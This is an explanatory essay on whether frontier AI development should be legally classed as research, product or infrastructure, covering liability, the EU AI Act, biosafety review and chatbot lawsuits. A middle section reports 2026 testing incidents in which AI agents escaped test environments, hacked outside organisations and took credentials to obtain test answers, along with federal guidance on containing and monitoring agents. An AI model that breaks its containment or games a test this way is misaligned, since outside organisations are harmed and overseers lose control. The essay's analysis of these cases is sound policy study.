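# Whether frontier AI should be regulated as research, as product, or as infrastructure

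## Background: what is being classified, and what the label decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers and scholars in the United States and the European Union disagree about what kind of activity this is. Laboratories run experiments, manufacturers sell products and utilities operate infrastructure, each under its own long-settled rules. Frontier developers do something that resembles all three, often with the same model in the same year.

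Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, summarizing workshops they ran in 2023, noted that some people use "frontier" for models at or beyond the current limit of what AI can do, while others use it for any model above a certain level of risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the second sense, defining frontier models by the severe danger they could pose to public safety. A model that meets this definition stays on the frontier long after its rivals have overtaken it. Toner and Fist thought the first sense more workable for regulators, and most laws approximate it by the amount of computing power used in training.

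### One model, six stages

Imagine a company, Dunmore, with offices in California and customers in America and Europe. Its newest model is Larch.

To train Larch, Dunmore's engineers spend several months running an enormous quantity of text and computer code through thousands of chips, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until Larch predicts the next fragment of text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Dunmore's staff discover what Larch can do after training it, rather than specifying its abilities in advance. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice.

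In the next stage, internal use, Dunmore's own staff have Larch write code and design experiments for its successor before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this stage from development because the system is already doing useful work, though only inside the organisation that built it. The internal version often has fewer restrictions. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research, and may let an internal system change company code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot could do. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to appear inside the companies first, and some never to be released.

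The third stage, testing, overlaps with the second. Dunmore's staff and some outside specialists test whether Larch could break into computer networks, evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that the results should determine whether the company releases the model freely, releases it with safeguards or holds it back. By the time the testers finish, Dunmore's engineers have been using Larch for three months.

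Dunmore then releases Larch as a hosted service. The model stays on computers that Dunmore controls, and customers reach it through a chatbot or a programming interface that connects it to their own software. Dunmore can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or switch it off.

Nine months later the company also publishes Larch's weights. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) explains that open-weight models disclose their learned parameters so that other developers can adapt them; fully open-source models may also come with the training code. Anyone can now run Larch on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests, and Dunmore cannot recall the copies. Many developers never publish their models' weights, and others publish them on the day of first release.

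The last stage is dependence, which Dunmore does not decide on. A hospital connects Larch to its patient records, and a bank builds it into customer service and fraud checks. Real hospitals have begun to do this. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (September 2026) announced a link between ChatGPT and Epic, a widely used patient-records system, with HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai among the launch partners. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit. In OpenAI's evaluation, physicians gave 4,363 ratings and judged 99.1% of the responses safe, leaving about forty that were not rated safe.

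Banks were moving more slowly. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found that their use of generative AI in critical functions was apparently limited, but warned that growing use could make them critically dependent on outside providers. On 31 August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, called in a letter for financial institutions to ensure that their critical outside suppliers are resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Three days later ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, reports almost three hours between the first and last entries on Anthropic's status page. People who had planned to switch from one service to another had no obvious alternative. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers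 identified no common cause, so the failures may have been a coincidence or may have come from a shared dependency.

### What classification does

Classification is a decision by a court, legislature or agency that something falls in a legal category, so that the rules of that category apply. The category determines who must act, whether they must act before harm occurs or are only liable afterwards, what a victim has to prove, and which agency, if any, is in charge.

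Suppose that Larch, summarising a hospital patient's record, leaves out an allergy, and the patient receives the wrong drug. If a court treats Larch as a product, the patient can sue Dunmore as its seller and must show that Larch was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at Dunmore was careless. If the court treats Larch as a service, the patient will ordinarily have to prove that Dunmore, the hospital or both were careless. Classification also determines how early officials get involved. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Those duties exist because medicines and reactors have long had regulatory categories of their own.

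Legislatures classify by writing definitions into statutes, and agencies by issuing regulations within the powers a statute gives them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an agency can draw on specialists and revise its definition fairly quickly, whereas a statute is slow to change but carries more democratic authority and is harder to overturn in court. A legislature can combine the two approaches by setting a general definition and letting an agency fill in and update the details. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done this in part by fixing its cost threshold in the statute and letting a state agency reset its computing threshold from 2027.

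Courts classify when they have to resolve a dispute. In the United States, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. A judge in an injury case may therefore have to decide whether Larch is a product before any legislature has considered the question.

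One thing can carry several labels, because the labels serve different rules. A vaccine is the object of research during its trials and a product once a company sells it. An electrical transformer is a product to the firm that made it and part of the infrastructure to the grid operator that installs it. Likewise, a state court that calls Larch a product in an injury suit does not settle whether European safety law covers it or whether a bank regulator may inspect Dunmore.

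### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a motorist looks at a phone while driving and causes a fatal collision. The victim's family must show that the driver owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury, and the causal link must not be too remote. Reasonable care is an objective standard. The Ninth Circuit's *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined*, a model jury instruction for railway workers' injury cases, defines it as the care that reasonably prudent people would use in similar circumstances.

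Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. A contractor who blasts rock and cracks the walls of a nearby house must pay for the damage, however carefully the crew laid the charges. Product liability is strict in this sense, but the claimant must still prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition.

Strict liability is clearly better for victims, but its effect on the conduct of potential injurers is less obvious. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard analysis. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. Society aims to minimise *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If courts measure harm correctly and set the standard of care at the right level, strict liability and negligence both lead a potential injurer to choose the best *x*, but they differ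 in how much of the activity they encourage.

An invented example shows how negligence and strict liability differ. Suppose a contractor can spend $1,000 per blast on precautions that cut the chance of $1 million in damage from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Expected harm falls from $10,000 to $1,000, so the contractor takes the precautions under either rule. Under negligence, the careful contractor then owes nothing, and the neighbours bear the remaining $1,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, the contractor bears that loss too, so a blast costs the contractor $2,000 instead of $1,000. A blast worth $1,500 to the contractor will therefore go ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. It should not go ahead, because its total cost to the contractor and the neighbours is $2,000.

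For Dunmore, a negligence rule concerns how carefully the company built and tested Larch, and has little effect on how many such models it trains or how widely it sells them. Strict liability affects all of these, and the court does not have to decide how careful a frontier developer ought to be. This analysis assumes that Dunmore could pay for whatever harm it caused.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

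Lawsuits for damages apply after harm has happened. Other rules apply beforehand, whether or not anyone ever gets hurt. Licensing, the strictest, forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. A testing requirement is milder, since the company must assess the danger and perhaps report the result but may not need permission to go on. Fines can work either way, because a regulator may fine a company for the harm it did or for skipping a required test that would have found nothing wrong. Lawsuits also affect conduct beforehand, because a sensible company takes the prospect of being sued into account.

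Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For Dunmore, these considerations favour different approaches. Its engineers know more about Larch than any official does, which favours leaving precautions to them and suing when things go wrong. Toner and Fist (2023) judged that agencies lacked the capacity, and the field lacked the settled methods, for mandatory safety measures or licences to train models, and recommended starting with reporting duties. But the engineers' knowledge is also limited if a model's dangerous abilities can surprise the people who trained it.

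Limits on what a company can pay favor regulation. A company with $100,000 in assets that might cause $1 million of damage stands to lose only the $100,000, so it has too little reason to guard against the rest. Dunmore is far richer, but the harms that worry Anderljung and colleagues, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could exceed any company's assets. A victim might also never trace the harm to Dunmore, especially if the attacker used a copy of the published weights. Running costs favor liability, because a liability system spends money only when harm occurs, while a regulator must inspect harmless activities as well as dangerous ones. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone, since the regulator's ignorance weakens regulation, and the chance that injurers won't be sued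 or can't pay weakens liability.

Duties that apply before any harm occurs can still come too late. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited from product regulation the assumption that duties begin when something enters the market. But Larch was already in use inside Dunmore, with fewer safeguards, months before its release. European law is unsettled on such internal use. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, apart from a narrow exemption for scientific research, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open, with serious arguments on each side.

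### Three labels

The argument for classifying frontier AI development as scientific research starts with the training run, an experiment whose outcome developers cannot fully predict. Free societies generally let people do research without permission and restrict only the experiments that endanger others.

Larch can also be seen as a product, because it has a maker, a price and paying customers. A company that profits from selling something is usually better able than its customers to make it safe, and to bear or insure against the loss when it turns out to be faulty.

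The case for treating Larch as infrastructure begins with the hospital's patients and the bank's depositors, who never chose it and would suffer if it failed. Operators of essential systems have traditionally owed the public continuous service, security against attack and sometimes access on fair terms, as well as a sound product.

### Does the label fit, and would it do good?

Most arguments about these labels confuse two questions. The first is whether the facts about Larch match the legal meaning of research, product or infrastructure. The second is whether applying the label would have good consequences. An industry lawyer who argues that Larch cannot be a product because product liability would ruin small developers has answered the second question as if it were the first. A campaigner who concludes that AI must be infrastructure because they want a strong regulator has made the same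 mistake.

The law of dangerous activities shows how much a label can change liability. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous" activity is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. Courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) accepts the danger requirement but rejects the rarity requirement, arguing that strict liability's advantages in controlling risk do not depend on rarity. Driving, for example, fails the definition because nearly everyone does it, and by Shavell's argument that would be a fault in the definition.

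Judges mainly decide whether a label fits, although they also consider the rule's purpose when a definition is vague. A legislature can also consider whether the duties attached to the label are desirable, and it can treat the two questions separately. If it likes the duties but doubts that the label fits, it can enact the duties alone. For instance, it could require Dunmore to keep Larch running for ninety days after telling hospitals it will be withdrawn, without deciding whether Dunmore is a utility.

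## Frontier development as scientific research

Dunmore's engineers run experiments, write up their results and call their department a research lab. Lawyers use the word "research" more narrowly. American and European rules contain several definitions of it, each for a different purpose, and Larch fits some better than others.

### American definitions

The best-known American definition of research comes from the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people who take part in studies. According to Marshall University's staff guidance, work counts as research if it is systematic and "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and developing, testing or evaluating something can qualify. Millersville University's *Does my project meet the Federal definition of research?* explains that systematic work needs a methodical plan and a well-defined question, and that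 generalizable knowledge is information expected to add to a scholarly field's knowledge.

Because the definition includes the word "designed", whether work counts as research depends on its purpose. If Dunmore trains forty small models to find out how quickly ability grows with the amount of training text, and publishes the result, that is research. Larch's training run is harder to classify. The engineers followed a methodical plan and learned a good deal, and the definition explicitly includes development and testing. But they set out to build something to sell, and most of what they learned concerns Larch. Dunmore also keeps the general lessons to itself, so they add nothing to any scholarly field. An ethics board would probably not call the run research.

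Even if it did, the Common Rule would rarely reach Dunmore. The rule requires a human subject, which broadly means a living person whom the investigators deal with directly or whose identifiable private information they use. Text from public websites is mostly not private in this sense. A test of whether Larch helps two hundred recruited students plan laboratory work does involve human subjects, but the rule covers only research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. AmeriCorps (2024), the national service agency, adopted the rule on those terms. Dunmore pays for its own studies, so nobody has to review the student test unless the company works with a university that reviews all such studies. The Food and Drug Administration has its own definition for experiments on people with drugs, devices and other products it oversees, and its rules apply whoever pays. They would matter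 to a hospital trying out Larch as a diagnostic device.

An ethics board reviewing the student test would consider the students' safety and consent. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so the board should not weigh whether Larch could help someone attack a water company.

Another American definition comes from the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which the Reagan administration issued because it worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology. The policy defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, because companies and governments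 ordinarily restrict their results. If national security requires control of fundamental research, the funding agency must classify the work, and must consider doing so before awarding the money. Officials may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

Larch fails this test because Dunmore publishes some papers and eventually Larch's weights, but keeps its training data, its methods and the record of its failed runs secret. The policy also covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. Its stated rationale was that American science depends on the free exchange of ideas, and it cited a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study that found open scientific communication had contributed little to the leakage of technology to the Soviet Union. A company that keeps its results secret adds little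 to that exchange. Dunmore's interpretability group, which studies how models work internally and publishes nearly everything, comes much closer to fundamental research, although it too lacks federal funding.

### The European exclusions

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies regardless of who funds their work, but it excludes some research. The summary in INNOQ's annotated copy of *Article 2* lists scientific research among the main exclusions, along with military and national security uses and personal, non-professional use.

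Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that this covers only models built for science and used for nothing else. Dunmore sells Larch, so the exclusion does not cover it. Pistillo also relies on Recital 25, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the Act, which distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research and under which the Act still applies to product-oriented work once a system is in service.

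Because the Act does not define scientific research, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH exempts scientific research from some duties if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and it treats work on scaling up production as product development. Applied to AI, these rules suggest asking about scale and purpose. Suppose Dunmore trains a small, contained and commercially useless model with a deliberate hidden flaw, to see whether safety training removes it. Article 2(6) would cover that work, but not an internal copy of Larch that writes training code for its successor, because that copy serves the next product. Pistillo sees problems with both questions. On scale, the Large Hadron Collider is vast but purely scientific. On purpose, EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific.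 Purpose is also hard to determine, because a general finding about how models learn may be used in next year's training run.

Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service, whatever the purpose, except testing in real-world conditions. Larch's training and laboratory testing therefore seem to fall outside the Act until Larch enters service. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union, so Dunmore comes under the Act when its staff in Dublin start working with an assistant built on Larch.

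For a general-purpose model, as opposed to a system built around one, the Act refers only to placing on the market. Pistillo argues, however, that a company will normally build its model into a system before staff use it, since they can do little with a bare model, and that Recital 97 treats the model as on the market once the provider puts that system into service. But Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

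The European Commission's 2025 guidelines follow Recital 97. According to its *General FAQ* about them, a provider places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. If Dunmore uses Larch to screen job applicants in Dublin, the Act applies. If Larch only writes code for its successor, whether the Act applies depends on whether that work is essential to a product that does not exist yet. The Commission expects to assess such cases one by one, and its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the AI Office had been expected to clarify providers' duties during development, but that the guidelines offer no significant explanation.

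Some duties nevertheless apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ computing operations in training, the level at which the Act presumes that it is as capable as the most advanced models. Dunmore would know this before the run began. Pistillo adds that Article 55 and the EU's code of practice require providers to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe therefore gains less from the research exclusions than their wording suggests. The exclusions help most when a company never sells its model or puts it to ordinary use.

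European legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not address this question. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Its main changes concern the timetable, relief for smaller companies and, according to the European Parliament's summary, real-world testing of high-risk systems in certain regulated sectors. Requests for clarity have come mostly from medicine, where stakeholders want more detail on the research exemptions for pre-clinical work and the development of medical products, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website.

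### Research left free and research under supervision

Even research excluded from the AI Act has to meet some standards. Recital 25, in the text published by the AI Act Explorer, requires all research and development to follow recognised ethical and professional standards and EU law, but it does not put anyone in charge of checking compliance.

People who call frontier development research may want opposite things from regulators. Developers tend to be thinking of fields like mathematics, where researchers can start work without asking anyone. Some of their critics are thinking of virology, where researchers must get a committee's approval before handling stored viruses. The two fields differ in how much harm the work could do to other people if it goes wrong. Showing that frontier development is research would therefore not show that developers should be free to proceed without review.

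Biosafety committees are an example of supervising research in advance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, sets rules for experiments with engineered genetic material at institutions it funds for such work. A microbiologist who wants to move a gene from a disease-causing bacterium into a harmless laboratory strain first assigns each organism to one of four risk groups, which range from microbes that do not make healthy adults ill to those that cause deadly diseases that usually have no treatment. She then considers what the new gene might add to the strain and proposes one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building where staff wear pressurised suits or work through sealed cabinets.

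She then registers the experiment with her institution's biosafety committee, which has at least five members, including two from outside the institution. The committee checks her classification, the room and her staff's training, and can require stricter containment. She must wait for its approval before starting riskier experiments. She may start less risky ones on the day she registers them, and the safest are exempt. A few experiments, such as deliberately giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it, also require the approval of the NIH's director. If her plans change, she goes back to the committee. She and her institution must report significant accidents to the NIH within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. The NIH can suspend or withdraw funding from an institution that breaks the rules.

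Under a 2017 framework, a panel of officials from several disciplines also had to review proposals for experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more deadly before the US health department would fund them. The panel asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the likely benefits justified the risks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous work until the replacement was ready.

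### The same review for a training run

No law requires Dunmore to put a training run through such a review, but one could work as follows. The engineer in charge of Larch's successor would register the run, stating the computing power, the data, the tasks the model will practise on and the tools it will have. Larch's test results would replace the risk group, with an allowance for any risk the larger run might add. Containment would cover which networks the model can reach, who can copy its weights, and who monitors it and can shut it down. A committee with at least two members from outside Dunmore would then approve the plan, tighten it or send it back.

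A model gains its abilities during the experiment, so one approval at the start would not be enough. The committee might approve a quarter of the computing budget at a time and have the team stop, test the model and reclassify it before going on. Tests of hacking ability would need their own registration, since the testers deliberately remove safeguards. Containment would also have to be stronger than in biology in one respect, because a model that has practised hacking, unlike a microbe, may look for ways out.

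The biological model's weaknesses would matter more at Dunmore. A biosafety committee belongs to the institution it supervises, which is a modest conflict of interest at a university, but at Dunmore the committee would be delaying its employer's main product. The NIH's power also depends on its grants, and Dunmore takes none, so any binding version would need a statute. Some proposals go further and would let a public agency refuse or delay the run.

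### The argument for leaving development free

Defenders of research freedom for frontier developers rely on the premises that nobody can know the results of a training run in advance, that inquiry should not need permission, and that harm comes from use.

The claim about results has good support. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A sceptic can reply that uncertainty is not unique to science, since a film studio does not know whether a film will sell. Developers can also predict some results. They spend enormous sums because they expect a larger run to produce a more capable model, and Pistillo cites measurements in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019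 and 2025. But Dunmore cannot tell from a trend in general ability whether its next model will be able to evade a monitor or design a toxin, and surprises of that kind are the ones that matter here.

The more serious objection is that if nobody knows whether an experiment will produce something dangerous, that is a reason to supervise it. Even if supervisors can predict the results no better than the engineers can, their approval need not be a guess. Like a biosafety committee, they can consider the worst outcome that is reasonably likely and whether the laboratory could contain it. Unpredictable results therefore support leaving research free only where the worst plausible result is tolerable or the containment is sound.

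The premise about permission draws on long experience. Officials are poor judges of which research will prove valuable, and the people who would have benefited from a discovery cannot protest when someone prevents it. In the United States, researchers can also invoke the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think it protects academic AI research and probably gives commercial research weaker protection.

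Yet scientists do ask for permission when they experiment on people or dangerous microbes, and some have restrained themselves without being asked. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers from 1940 onwards for fear of helping Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld result was that carbon would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Defenders of free inquiry can also cite this episode, because no official ordered the physicists to keep quiet. They can add that review tends to spread to harmless work. But exemptions for low-risk work answer much of that complaint, and federal agencies widened the Common Rule's exemptions for studies such as surveys when they revised it in the 2010s. A review confined to the largest training runs would affect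 only a handful of companies.

Secrecy weakens the premise further in Dunmore's case. The Reagan administration tied its protection of fundamental research to publication, so a company that hides its results cannot easily claim protection on the same grounds. The company could point out that businesses have always experimented in private without a licence, but that freedom usually has limits. Under REACH, for example, chemical companies get relief for scientific research only if it uses small quantities under controlled conditions.

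The remaining premise, that harm comes from use, matters most for policy because it determines where a legislature should act. Larch's weights do nothing in storage. The patient whose allergy Larch left out of a summary was harmed because a hospital used Larch. On this view, the law should regulate the sale of Larch and the hospital's use of it, but not Dunmore's laboratory. Until July 2026, the question of whether a model could harm outsiders during testing was largely hypothetical.

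### The testing incidents of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent came from its internal testing. OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, with their refusals reduced and the safeguards for public products switched off. The models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it. The prototype was an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

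Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's later technical report, describes how the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also reached credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own internal systems. They also broke into four accounts on four other services, though OpenAI had seen no sign of wider damage to those services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs, another technology company, had found the agent in its systems.

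The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model's actions affected fifteen outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had no prior information about. The third involved a company's internet-facing application. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

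OpenAI said its models had broken out of their isolated environment. Anthropic said that it and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet while telling them that they had no connection and were in a simulation. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not want. Its account of the models' conduct only partly supports that description. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then persuaded itself that it was not. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

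Models from other companies, including Google and Meta, also escaped from tests that summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Johnson also reports that many researchers at frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands of such escapes were possible.

These incidents refute the third premise in its simple form. Hugging Face had not bought or used OpenAI's prototype, or agreed to take part in the test. The harm happened during development. One of the models responsible, the prototype, was never going to be a product, so a rule that applied only after release would never have covered it.

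If a defender counts testing as use in order to attribute the harm to use, then regulating use means regulating the laboratory, and developers can no longer ask for it to be left alone. A better reply is that the failures were ordinary lapses in computer security, for which the law already has remedies, though who should pay is a separate question and criminal charges look unlikely. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general view that federal hacking law does not fit, because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Masnick adds that there was little real damage.

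That reply has some force. The breaches were serious but limited, and Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own cases. But ordinary lapses also explain many accidents in biology, and biosafety committees examine containment before work begins. If an outside reviewer had asked Anthropic and Irregular to prove that the test machines could not reach the internet, they would have learned the answer before the first breach instead of three months after it. OpenAI's case is less clear, since its models got out through a flaw nobody had known about. A reviewer would probably have missed the flaw too, but might have insisted on closer monitoring, and Axios reported that there had been warning signs for weeks.

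The premise holds only for some research. Publishing a theorem about learning algorithms, or training a small model with no access to anything, still harms nobody until someone puts the results to use. But training and testing highly capable agents can harm outsiders directly, so a mathematician's freedom is the wrong model for that part of Dunmore's work.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

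The federal government responded on 16 October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written by its standards institute, NIST, with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies use "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, for AI generally.

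The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether stated or implied. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This definition probably covers Anthropic's incidents as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic told its models to attack a target and set no limits on where to look, but it also told them they were in a closed simulation, which implied a limit. The agencies' examples of what a control incident could involve include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. They define near-misses separately so that companies can learn from those too.

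The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Companies should give agents only the access a task needs, state the task's limits clearly, keep agents off the network or restrict them to an approved list of destinations, and build a way to stop them quickly. The agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Companies should also rehearse their response, score incidents by severity, and work with independent auditors. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume, tell the affected parties and the government, and share information publicly. Johnson reports that the agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

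Monitoring may be the hardest part. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test, because people could not read that much data. Johnson also reports that critics have doubts about the outside reviewers, who come mostly from a few small research organisations, including METR, and seldom from established security firms.

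Much of this resembles what a biosafety committee would require, including containment before work begins, outside scrutiny, accident reports and a check before restarting. But the agencies took their model from cybersecurity, and under their scheme the developer decides whether a training run or test may start and chooses its own auditors. A university that defied its biosafety committee could lose its NIH funding, whereas the October guidance carries no penalty for a developer that ignores all ten practices.

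## Frontier models as products

Developers can ignore the federal guidance of October 2026, but they can still be sued over what they sell. Once Dunmore releases Larch, people it harms can sue. They must prove a defect if the judge treats Larch as a product, and usually negligence if the judge treats it as a service. American judges drew this distinction with bottles, cars and power tools in mind, and since 2024 bereaved families have asked them to apply it to chatbots.

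### Why services and software stayed outside

Strict product liability developed in response to mass production. Before then, SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, local businesses answered to customers who knew them. Once factories sold through wholesalers and shops, an injured customer had no contract with the manufacturer and little chance of finding out which step in production had gone wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective goods even if nobody had been careless, because they could anticipate dangers that the public could not and could treat insurance as a cost of doing business. His colleagues decided the case on negligence, but in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor wrote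 the majority opinion that made strict liability the law of California.

These reasons are weaker for services. A homeowner who hires an architect has a contract with her and can ask what she did. The house is one of a kind, so a jury has no standard version to compare it with and can judge the design only by asking what a competent architect would have done, which is the test for negligence.

The usual starting point for a definition is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which describes a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Personal property means movable things, not land or buildings. Other items, including buildings and electricity, count when they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible goods. Electricity is intangible, but a company sells identical units of it to thousands of households, and a fault in the supply can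 burn a house down. Legislatures can override this definition, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would declare AI systems to be products, but most American cases so far have depended on the judge-made rule.

Judges long thought that software, unlike electricity, was not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and Morrison Foerster's commentary *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a traditional hesitation to treat any intangible good as a product. Besides being intangible, software often delivers words, pictures and ideas, and courts generally refuse to impose strict liability for those. In 2002 a federal court in Connecticut heard a mother's claim that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son. It held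 that the game was not a product for that purpose, because the alleged harm came from its ideas. Another court took the same view of the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books. Judges separate a physical object from the ideas it conveys, so a publisher is strictly liable if the ink in a novel poisons a reader, but not if the plot inspires a reader to commit murder.

Apps blur this distinction between products and ideas because they perform functions as well as convey information. In a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, a Florida trial judge held in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver, which was a complaint about how the app worked, not about the ideas in it.

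### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had employed both founders before and after they ran the company. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. According to her complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, had long romantic conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

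Garcia claimed, among other things, that the app was defectively designed, that the company had failed to warn parents and that it had been negligent. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech that users had a right to receive, and that Character.AI was a service, so product liability did not apply. They also denied owing Sewell any duty of care. The company's motion compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

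In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of these arguments on 21 May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' speech rights, but thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that they are.

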